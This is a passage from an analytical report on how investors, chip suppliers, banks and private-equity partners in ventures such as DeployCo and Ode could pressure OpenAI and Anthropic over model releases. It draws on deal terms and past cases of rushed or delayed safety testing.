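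Multiple partnerships also gave the cloud company access to some of the lab's core technology, sometimes with the right to test or commercialize it. One cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A lab that shares its technology can still withhold a model from the public, but it has less bargaining power because the investor could continue part of the work without the lab.

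The labs had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud services. According to public reports collected by the FTC, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment attached to the latest $4 billion of that investment.

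The partnerships were also hard to leave. Some of the labs' discounts on computing were significantly larger than certain publicly advertised ones. One cloud company calculated that if its partner lab ran out of money, the company could resell the computing capacity it had built for the lab or use it internally. An investor with that option can threaten to withdraw more convincingly than one whose equipment would sit idle. But AI chips were scarce at the time, and the company might have struggled to find other customers if there had been a surplus.

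The study was about competition, and Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, warned that such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI. Staff observed that companies varied in how much they had used their consultation rights, which leaves open whether any company used them to speed up or delay a model. The contracts that have become public since then also don't show whether investors used the rights they hold.

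### Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the two companies agreed to new terms that tied several of Microsoft's rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Willison (2026) collected the companies' public statements on this clause. Under the October terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, were to last until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI also committed to spending $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Lockwood.

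On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it remained the same. On April 27, they announced new terms under which Microsoft's licence and its share of OpenAI's revenue no longer depend on AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describe the main changes.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
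|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, with some exclusive rights | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Sales through other cloud companies | Largely barred until AGI | Allowed, but products launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

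Under the old clause, a lot of money depended on a technical judgment about whether OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI stood to gain from an early finding, which would have freed it from exclusivity and from sharing its revenue, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. Judgments about what a model can do also matter for safety, because more capable models usually need stricter precautions. These payments no longer depend on the AGI judgment, which is probably healthier.

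Microsoft still has a financial interest in when OpenAI releases its models because it receives a share of the sales. The cap on total payments could weaken that interest. If OpenAI's payments would reach the cap before the end of 2030 anyway, a 90-day delay only postpones money Microsoft will eventually get. If they would fall short of the cap, any sales lost to the delay reduce Microsoft's total. The revenue share doesn't let Microsoft order a release in either case.

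The events before the April agreement suggest how an investor can use a contractual right without going to court. OpenAI wanted to offer its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft was concerned that the sales would violate its Azure contract, according to reporting by The Information that The Decoder summarizes. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly negotiated the changes personally. Microsoft hinted it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, as Directions on Microsoft notes.

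OpenAI gained the right to sell through other clouds. Microsoft no longer had to share revenue with OpenAI, and its own share of OpenAI's revenue would now continue through 2030 regardless of technological progress. Exclusivity seems to have given Microsoft bargaining power, but the dispute was over who could sell OpenAI's models, and safety had no obvious part in it.

### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank made part of its investment in OpenAI conditional on the company changing its legal structure. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion due in the spring and $30 billion at the end of the year. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by December 31.

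OpenAI finished the restructuring in October, and SoftBank completed its remaining $22.5 billion investment in December. The deadline must have made delay unattractive, but OpenAI had its own reasons to want a structure that made raising money easier. Nobody can tell from this sequence whether OpenAI would have moved more slowly without SoftBank's condition.

SoftBank had a strong say in whether OpenAI restructured by a certain date, but much less in who would run the company afterwards, because the restructuring left the choice of directors with the OpenAI Foundation.

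An investor could attach the same kind of condition to the launch of a model. The closest known term is in Amazon's funding for OpenAI, part of which depends on a technological milestone or a public offering. A long safety delay could push back the milestone if it slowed research as well as sales. The delay would matter less if OpenAI could reach the milestone with an unreleased model or went public first.

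### Anthropic's suppliers as financiers

Anthropic's agreements with its suppliers mostly tie money to revenue or to computing equipment. In April 2026, Anthropic said Google would invest $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic hit performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The October prospectus described up to $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request through December 2030. Google's purchase in the November private sale used half of that, leaving $10 billion.

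Access to the remaining money depends partly on conditions in certain computing contracts with third parties and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders can't work out how far revenue could fall before Google was entitled to defer payment.

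One delayed model would probably make little difference. Measuring revenue over a whole year softens the effect of a bad quarter. If a 90-day delay cost Anthropic 10% of a quarter's sales, the lost $1.7 billion would be about 5% of its $33.3 billion in revenue from the first nine months of 2026, and a smaller share of a full year's revenue. Even if Google deferred the whole $10 billion, the delayed money would equal about 4% of the roughly $248 billion Anthropic had from its earlier reserves and the offering.

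Under an agreement signed in April 2026, Amazon offers Anthropic up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity in their commercial contracts. The older convertible notes that Amazon holds carry no interest. According to Zinner, when one falls due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by reducing what it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Amazon would then rely less on Anthropic having the cash to repay it, but only to the extent that Amazon owes Anthropic money at the time.

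The chip maker AMD agreed in July 2026 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which is to buy up to two gigawatts of AMD's chips (measured by the electricity they use), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AMD Says Will Invest up to $5 Bn in Anthropic* (2026). The money becomes available as AMD delivers the chips and Anthropic starts using them. AMD paid the first $2.5 billion early, in the November private sale, so Anthropic has to go beyond the first milestones to receive the remaining $2.5 billion, Zinner explains.

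Anthropic could hold back a model and still meet its capacity milestones with Amazon and AMD, because it can use new chips for research or for the models it already sells. The payments tied to these milestones create pressure more indirectly, by rewarding Anthropic for adding capacity. That capacity brings more fixed costs, which make a later delay more expensive.

#### Broadcom's three roles

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment that uses TPUs, AI chips that Google designed with Broadcom's help. Anthropic has committed $125.2 billion to a five-year lease of the equipment, and Broadcom has agreed to finance up to $42 billion of that, about a third, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom has also owned about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares since November 20.

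Anthropic cannot draw this money as cash. It gives Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly rent. The notes carry interest of 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. If it covered $1 billion of rent with notes and left them unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%. Broadcom may also be able to turn notes into Anthropic shares.

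The harshest terms apply if Anthropic defaults. If it fails to make certain payments or meet certain obligations, much of the remaining rent could come due immediately, and Anthropic could at the same time face limits on using Broadcom's financing to pay it. A delayed model would trigger this clause only if it left Anthropic without enough cash to pay the rent.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financier creates "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to computing power. Broadcom should want Anthropic to prosper because it is a shareholder, but as a supplier it also wants high prices and reliable payment. Its interests as a supplier probably dominate, because $1 billion of shares is small compared with a $125.2 billion lease.

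Broadcom would also lose heavily if the relationship broke down, so a threat to leave would be hard to carry out. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's supply commitments with each supplier's revenue. The commitments equal about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, but only 4.1% of Alphabet's, 2.1% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's. The three cloud companies could more easily do without Anthropic's business, although a public break could cost Amazon and Alphabet far more by lowering the value of their shares.

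### Altman's removal and return in November 2023

The clearest case of investors using influence that no contract gave them is Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023. On November 17, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with directors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote on the board, which belonged to OpenAI's non-profit. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

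Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision, and some considered suing. Within three days, Microsoft announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research group at Microsoft, and made clear that their colleagues could join them.

Microsoft's licence made this plan more credible. In an interview that week, which the FTC later quoted, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, computing capacity and data to do so. Because Microsoft already held those rights, OpenAI's directors could understand what they might lose without Microsoft having to exercise them.

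More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees also signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They could have emptied the company within days, which no investor could do alone. Loyalty to Altman was one motive, but many also had money at stake. They had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

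Credit for the result is hard to divide between investors and staff. Microsoft offered the staff jobs at a company that had computing capacity and a licence to the technology they had been working on. The offer was effective because the staff were willing to leave, since Microsoft could not have rebuilt OpenAI with Altman and Brockman alone. Had most employees backed the board, investors would have had a much weaker case for bringing Altman back.

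Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's new board. It gave up the seat in 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, but said it would continue to receive information from OpenAI.

An independent review by the law firm WilmerHale later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, led OpenAI's board to remove Altman, although the removal is often remembered as an attempt to slow down a reckless company. OpenAI's new board oversaw the review and published only a summary. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the precise dynamics remain contested.

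If the review is right, investors and staff reversed a decision about who should lead OpenAI, not about a model's safety. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but couldn't make the dismissal last. A board that stopped a release on safety grounds would also need its staff to keep working and its financiers to keep paying. It might find their support easier to keep, because a few months' delay threatens people's jobs and shares less than the company's collapse would, and some of the staff would probably agree with the decision.

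## When private equity firms and banks hold several roles at once

Microsoft had influence over OpenAI in 2023 because it was a supplier and a licensee as well as an investor. Private equity firms and banks own much smaller stakes in the labs, but some also hold several roles. Blackstone has bought shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. It also co-founded a consulting business with Anthropic, helps finance Anthropic's chips, and owns companies that might buy Anthropic's products.

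The consulting business is one of two that the labs announced within a week of each other in May 2026. Each lab set up a separate company, with money from private equity firms, to help other businesses use its models. Many of the intended customers are portfolio companies, which private equity firms own wholly or partly. A firm that invests in one of these ventures may therefore also be the sole owner of some of the venture's customers.

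### OpenAI's Deployment Company

OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, on May 11. DeployCo sends engineers into customers' businesses to find tasks that AI could do and build systems to do them. Nineteen investment firms, consultancies and software installers joined as partners, led by TPG, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as co-leads. DeployCo launched with more than $4 billion in investment. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and controls it.

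Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reported that investors in the consulting arm are guaranteed a minimum return of 17.5% and that their profits are capped. It noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the guarantee. Quartz described the return as 17.5% a year for five years and reported that OpenAI would keep super-voting shares, which carry extra votes.

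In March, Vinn and Hu (2026) reported for Reuters that OpenAI was offering private equity firms early access to its newest models and preferred equity, a kind of share that usually gets paid before ordinary shares. Private Equity Wire's *OpenAI offers enhanced terms to private equity in enterprise AI push* added that the offer included protection against losses. These terms were still under negotiation, so the final contract may not include the early access.

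| Term | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | 19, led by TPG | OpenAI |
| Money raised | More than $4 billion | OpenAI |
| Control | OpenAI owns the majority | OpenAI |
| Valuation | $10 billion before the new money | Axios |
| OpenAI's own contribution | $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion | Quartz |
| Guaranteed return | 17.5% a year for five years | Quartz |
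| Cap on investors' profits | Level not reported | Axios |
| Early access to new models | Offered in March; final terms unknown | Vinn and Hu |

#### What the guarantee could cost

The press reports leave open whether investors get the return every year or all at once. If they get it every year, 17.5% of $4 billion is $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years, and they would still expect their original $4 billion back. If the return compounds until the end, the investors would be due

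$4 billion × 1.175⁵ ≈ $9.0 billion

which includes the original $4 billion.

DeployCo's own profits could cover some or all of the $700 million. If the venture underperforms, OpenAI has to make up the difference, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026). Even if DeployCo earned nothing, OpenAI could afford the full amount, which is about 0.6% of the $122 billion that investors committed to it in March.

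Raising money through DeployCo is still expensive for OpenAI. Broadcom charges Anthropic 9% interest on its chip notes, and if OpenAI could borrow $4 billion at that rate, it would save $340 million a year. OpenAI presumably accepts the higher cost because its new partners can bring it customers. OpenAI says they sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. The Next Web calls these portfolio companies a "captive" customer base, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement that any of them has to buy from DeployCo.

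The guarantee also changes who loses money when a model is late. If the investors' stake is proportional to their investment, their $4 billion bought about 29% of a company worth $14 billion. DeployCo would have to be worth about $31 billion after five years for that stake to reach $9 billion without help from OpenAI. If DeployCo is worth less, the investors still get $9 billion, so OpenAI bears the cost of any sales DeployCo loses to a delay. Investors who have reached the cap gain nothing from further sales.

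As investors in DeployCo, TPG and its partners have less reason than ordinary shareholders to worry about release dates. They are more like lenders, who mainly want OpenAI to stay able to pay. The guarantee gives OpenAI a little more reason to hurry, but 90 days of the guarantee costs only about $173 million. TPG's other interests could easily matter more, because it also has shares in OpenAI and owns companies that could use the new models.

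#### DeployCo since May

DeployCo began with about 150 engineers from Tomoro, a consulting firm that OpenAI agreed to buy. It later bought a second firm, Northslope, which brought the total to several hundred, according to *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, 赵's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. DeployCo was still choosing its first customers at that point and planned to favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI.

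According to the same article, an engineer from OpenAI's existing programme helped BBVA, a Spanish bank and founding partner of DeployCo, with an AI tool for analysing credit risk. BBVA's staff had spent months on the tool. The engineer redesigned it, partly by adding AI agents that check other agents' output, and its accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. BBVA therefore has both a stake in DeployCo's profits and a direct interest in how well OpenAI's models work.

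### Anthropic's venture with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs

On May 4, Anthropic announced its own venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and the private equity firm Hellman & Friedman. The partners named it "Ode with Anthropic" in July, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026).

The partners' announcements contain no dollar amounts. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the total at about $1.5 billion, citing The Wall Street Journal. Hoodline (2026), citing The New York Times, reports initial commitments of about $300 million each from Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and about $150 million from Goldman Sachs. Those commitments add up to about $1.05 billion, leaving roughly $450 million for the other backers (Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, GIC and Sequoia Capital).

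Anthropic did not offer private equity firms a guarantee like OpenAI's, according to Pipeline Road (2026), which summarizes Reuters' reporting from March. Ode's investors can therefore lose money if the company does badly. But $300 million is only about 0.02% of the $1.3 trillion Blackstone manages. Ode's work for Blackstone's portfolio companies could easily matter more to Blackstone than Ode's profits.

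The investors were open about the benefit to their own companies. In the joint announcement by Anthropic (2026) and its partners, Patrick Healy, chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, called the near-term value to the firm's portfolio companies "substantial". The announcement included the investors' portfolio companies in the initial customer base, alongside independent businesses.

Anthropic's engineers work inside Ode's team. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices. Engineers would learn from doctors and IT staff where the doctors lose time on paperwork, then build tools for tasks such as medical coding and getting insurers' approval for treatment. Anthropic aimed the service at mid-sized companies, like community banks and regional health systems, that can't build such tools themselves.

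Ode has grown mainly by buying consultancies. In May it bought Fractional AI, which ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI as part of the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). In August it bought Casper Studios, which helps companies use Claude in their existing software. Ode had roughly 100 engineers before the second purchase, according to Dina's *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (2026). Ode uses Claude by default and a rival's model where Claude doesn't fit.

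By November, Ode was pushing for clients to pay for results, The Information reported in *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. Ode would then lose income whenever a Claude-based system failed to do its job, so it would have a stronger interest in reliable models than a consultancy that charges by the hour.

Anthropic may soon repeat the arrangement in Europe. *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that Anthropic is planning a consultancy with the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin.

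### When an investor's own companies are the customers

A private equity firm makes most of its money by selling companies for more than it paid. Lichtenberg cites an earlier Fortune report that 85% of buyers consider a company's use of AI in its finance department when they value it. A firm that plans to sell a company in two years has a reason to get AI working there soon. Unlike an ordinary software salesperson, it can also tell the company's managers to adopt it.

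Once a company depends on a lab's model, the company's owner wants several things from the lab. Some concern only sales and computing capacity, but others could affect whether the lab releases, restricts or withdraws a model.

| What the owner wants | Does it affect release decisions? |
|---|---|
| Steady access | Rarely. It mostly affects how the lab shares out its computing capacity |
| New features early | Yes. It makes a delay less welcome |
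| Looser usage limits | Only if the limit is a safeguard, such as a block on some biology questions |
| No withdrawals | Yes. It makes the lab slower to remove a model that turns out to be dangerous |
| Reliability | Yes. It favours more testing before release |
| Security | Yes. It favours more testing, and stricter controls on who can use the model |

The pressure against withdrawing a model is probably stronger than the pressure against delaying one. A medical group can keep using its current Claude model if Anthropic delays a new one for 90 days, but if Anthropic withdraws the model that handles the group's billing, the billing stops until engineers move it to something else. Each new system that Ode or DeployCo builds makes it harder for the lab to undo a release. This effect should be weaker for Ode because it is willing to use rival models, and engineers who already work with several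 models can replace one more quickly.

Delays matter more to customers who have planned around a future model. In their announcements, OpenAI promises that its engineers will build for where the models' abilities "are headed", and Anthropic promises that its customers' systems will improve as Claude does. A company that has arranged its spring budget around a new ability has good reason to complain if a safety test pushes the release to summer, and the lab's engineers in its office will be the first to hear the complaint. They could also spot a dangerous fault in everyday use and report it to the lab before a wider release.

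An owner with many companies that use the same model also has a lot to lose from a bad release. Suppose a private equity firm owns 60 such companies, and a new version of the model would save each of them $200,000 over 90 days. A 90-day delay would then cost the companies $12 million in total. Suppose also that the new version has a 1% chance of containing a security flaw that would cost each company $30 million, and that 90 more days of testing would find it. The expected loss from releasing now is $18 million, so the firm should prefer to wait. If the chance of a flaw is only 0.5%, the expected loss falls to $9 million and the firm should prefer immediate release.

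But the firm can be careful without asking the lab to delay. As long as the lab still offers the old version, the firm can tell its 60 companies to keep using it until others have tried the new one. A firm that wants the new model early has to ask the lab, so labs are likely to hear more from impatient customers than from cautious ones, even if the two groups are equally large. The exception is when the danger comes from other people using the model. If criminals could use it to attack the firm's companies, keeping the old version wouldn't protect those companies, and the firm would have a reason to ask for a delay or tighter restrictions.

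#### How much influence the customers have

Neither venture gives its investors a formal say in what the lab releases. OpenAI controls DeployCo, which has no authority over OpenAI. According to Simplify's *Ode with Anthropic*, Ode's board includes Rodney Zemmel, who runs the Blackstone team that works with the firm's portfolio companies. As a director, he can help decide what Ode buys or whom it hires, but Ode's board has no authority over Anthropic's board.

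The investors could still influence a lab as the owners of large customers, but the ventures are small compared with the labs' other business. If Ode brought in 100 customers that each spent $10 million a year on Claude, they would provide $1 billion a year, or about 1.5% of Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI says more than one million businesses use its products, so the 2,000 that its partners sponsor are a small minority, although some must be far larger than the average customer.

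Private equity firms can also get the models without joining a venture. Thoma Bravo, which specializes in software companies, rejected the labs' proposals partly because it already had access to AI tools, according to Pipeline Road. A firm that buys the models without joining a venture can switch to another provider, just as any other customer can.

The published accounts of the two ventures describe no investor asking for an earlier release or looser safeguards, but such requests would probably be private, and both ventures are only seven months old. For now, the clearest effect is on sales. Fractional AI stopped working with OpenAI when it joined Ode, and a firm with money in DeployCo has a reason to steer its companies toward ChatGPT even where Claude would suit them better.

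### Goldman Sachs's six roles

Banks can hold more roles than private equity firms. Axios reported that Goldman Sachs was the only investor in both DeployCo and Anthropic's venture. Goldman is also a shareholder, an underwriter and a lender. It publishes research on listed companies, and its funds own businesses that could become the labs' customers.

Goldman invested in Anthropic as a shareholder in September 2025, through its growth equity fund (Anthropic, 2025). Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies, also lists Goldman among the investors in Anthropic's February 2026 round. Anthropic's valuation rose roughly sixfold, from $183 billion after the 2025 round to about $1.1 trillion at the offering price. A $100 million purchase in the 2025 round would therefore have gained about $500 million before dilution. Much of any such gain would go to the fund's clients, but Goldman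 also has an interest in their profits.

A long delay at Anthropic could lower its share price, so this role gives Goldman a reason to want to avoid one. Goldman could do little to prevent a delay with its votes, because the founders and the trust choose the directors.

#### Underwriting and lending

In June 2026, about a month after announcing the venture, Anthropic chose Goldman and Morgan Stanley to lead its public offering, according to The Next Web. The timing doesn't show that Goldman's investment won it the job, since both banks are usual choices for the largest offerings and Morgan Stanley was not among the venture's named backers.

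An underwriter's interest in a lab's decisions is strongest just before a share offering, because its fee depends on the sale. A successful new model would help the sale, but a serious accident could ruin it, so the bank has reason to want the lab to release the model and to do so carefully. US law adds to the bank's reasons for care, because buyers can sue underwriters over a misleading prospectus, and the banks' main defence is that they properly investigated its claims. That gives them a reason to insist that a lab disclose known dangers to shareholders, but not that it fix those dangers.

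Anthropic has gone public, and its banks have earned their fees. They may still hope to arrange future share sales or loans, which would give them a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's management. OpenAI has not yet gone public, so banks that want to work on its offering still have a direct interest in when it happens.

Goldman is also one of the banks that provide OpenAI's credit line. A lender gets the same interest whether a model is a modest success or a huge one, so it gains little from an early release. It loses only if the borrower can't repay. An ordinary 90-day delay wouldn't stop OpenAI from repaying, but a catastrophic accident might. Lenders should therefore be more cautious than shareholders, who get all the extra profit when a gamble works. The credit line was still unused at the end of March, so Goldman had little money at risk through it.

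Other banks lend far more to support Anthropic. In October, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley joined Blackstone in providing $63 billion to buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic's use, according to Law360's *4 Firms Steer Landmark $63B AI Financing Structure*. Morgan Stanley was leading the public offering at the time. Financing this large gives the financiers a reason to care about Anthropic's revenue for years after the underwriters' work is done. But a late model would worry them only if it threatened the payments they are owed, and Anthropic could cover a 90-day delay from its cash.

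#### Research, ventures and customers

Goldman's analysts also publish forecasts and recommendations about listed companies, and an underwriter's analysts usually begin covering a newly listed company within weeks. Rules separate these analysts from the bankers who arrange deals, but even an analyst with no conflict of interest can make delaying a release more awkward. If analysts expect a new Claude model in March and Anthropic releases it in June, the company will probably miss their revenue forecasts, and its share price may fall. That pressure comes from all the analysts who follow the company, so it would exist even if Goldman had no other connection to Anthropic.

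Goldman has invested roughly $150 million in Ode and holds an undisclosed share of DeployCo, so it has a financial interest in sales of both labs' models. A delayed Claude release would hurt Ode and might help DeployCo. If the reported terms apply to all the partners, Goldman's DeployCo investment has the guarantee, which leaves Goldman less exposed to a delay at OpenAI than to one at Anthropic.

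Finally, the bank's asset management business owns companies that might use the models. Marc Nachmann, who runs that business, said in the May announcement that the new venture could help Goldman's "expansive network of portfolio companies" adopt AI. Like Blackstone, Goldman wants its companies to get new features soon and avoid security disasters.

Most of these roles give Goldman a mild preference for releasing on time. Lending, the legal duty to check a prospectus, and owning companies that an accident could harm favour caution. A bank with all of these roles has more mixed incentives than a shareholder who owns only Anthropic stock. It also has more people in contact with the lab, and an executive who wants to complain about a delay could do so in several capacities.

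### The rules Anthropic set for its underwriters

Anthropic took the unusual step of limiting some of its 22 banks to a team of four senior bankers, according to a Reuters investigation that relied on unnamed sources and is summarized in *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026). One source thought Anthropic was likely afraid of leaks. The banks found a way around the limit.

Anthropic also asked some senior bank officers to sign agreements barring the core staff on the deal from working with its rivals for six months after the listing. The rivals included OpenAI, the coding company Cursor, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bankers and lawyers told Reuters that such broad exclusivity is rare, especially when it applies to individual bankers. At least one banker refused to sign, arguing that few staff could promise not to work with Anthropic's competitors.

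The six months run until May 19, 2027. If OpenAI goes public before then, a bank that agreed to the rule would have to staff the deal with people outside its Anthropic team. The reported rule does not restrict the bank's own investments or loans, so Goldman can remain a partner in DeployCo and a lender to OpenAI while its Anthropic team works with neither.

Most of the banks received documents through NetRoadshow, an online service that recorded who opened each page, marked each document with the banker's name and prevented anyone from saving a copy. The day before the marketing campaign began on November 10, one of the law firms sent out a draft that misstated the price range and the number of shares. It asked the banks to disregard the draft, and a corrected one reached them at about 2 a.m. New York time, leaving them several hours to review and approve it before the filing with the financial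 regulator. The known errors were in the price and the number of shares, so we can infer little from them about how well the banks had checked Anthropic's statements on safety. But a bank that obeyed a limit of four senior bankers would have fewer experienced people to do that checking.

The banks earned more than $500 million in fees. They were paid nothing for the 147 million extra shares because Anthropic had negotiated to pay no fee on them, as SpaceX did in its own offering. Without those shares, the offering raised about $81 billion, so the fee was a little over 0.6%. At the same rate, the extra shares would have earned the banks about $75 million more. If 22 banks had split the fees equally, each would have received about $23 million, though the lead banks normally take much more.

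These terms suggest that Anthropic had the stronger bargaining position. The banks were competing hard enough for the work to accept limits on their staff and give up part of their fee, so they were badly placed to tell Anthropic when to release a model. A company that needed a bank to rescue its finances might find it harder to ignore the bank's advice.

The rules protect Anthropic's secrets and do not address safety. They could stop a banker from telling OpenAI about an unreleased Claude model, but would not stop the banker from telling Anthropic that investors want the model released before the next quarterly results.

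## What the record of hurried, delayed and restricted releases shows

No banker or investor is publicly known to have asked a lab to hurry a model for the sake of its share price, so the labs' past decisions are the next best evidence. For each decision, it helps to know who made it, how much money was at stake, whether a document or witness connects investors to it, and what else could explain it. Competition is nearly always a possible explanation, because it gives a lab a reason to hurry regardless of who owns it.

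### Microsoft's early test of GPT-4

In 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India without telling them. The two companies had set up a joint safety board to review AI systems before release, but Microsoft ran the test without the board's clearance and reportedly against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this account to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

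Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and left in 2024 after it disbanded her team, gave a similar account in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

The evidence of an investor's role is stronger here than in any later case of haste. But Microsoft had access to the model and owned a search engine, so it could run the test itself without having to pressure anyone. It was also trying to catch up with Google in search, a reason to hurry that was unrelated to the value of its stake in OpenAI. A company with the same access and no stake could have done the same, although Microsoft got its access by investing.

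At the trial, Microsoft executive Michael Wetter acknowledged under cross-examination that his company had held effective approval rights over OpenAI's major corporate transactions, GeekWire reports. Microsoft had at one point supplied 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company. Wetter said Microsoft had never rejected a request. The rights did not cover models. OpenAI may also have avoided proposing anything it expected Microsoft to refuse, so the lack of rejections is only weak evidence that the rights made no difference.

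### Hurried testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's own leaders scheduled the launch of GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, for May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to meet that date. One of them complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. The Post's article appeared in July 2024 and was reprinted in the Sun Journal.

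The testers finished in a week. A team representative told the Post that this had been enough time, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held denied that the company had cut corners. She said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work and would allow more time in future.

OpenAI had also prepared for a bad result. In April its leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The testers rehearsed for weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The tests could therefore change which version OpenAI launched, but it planned to keep the launch date. This was better than having no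 fallback, but it still left OpenAI's safety advisers little time to study the results before recommending changes.

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, so a likely reason for the deadline was to get ahead of Google. Microsoft also stood to gain, because it sold OpenAI's models through Azure. But the Post's sources described pressure from OpenAI's leaders, and none mentioned a request from an investor.

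Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left in February, said the company had repeatedly rushed safety work to meet shipping dates. An emphasis on products could come from investors' expectations, managers' own ambitions or fear of Google, and neither man distinguished between these causes in his account.

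In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can be much faster than human testing, but they mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they don't fully replace months of probing by outside experts.

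Altman has since sounded more cautious. According to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he said in September 2026 that OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reach new levels of capability, so that safety work could make progress. That same week, he had also told employees that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work. A lab that did this would base its release date on its tests, the opposite of what OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

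### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic had made a promise of that kind in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The promise didn't depend on what other labs did.

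On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that omits the promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies finished.

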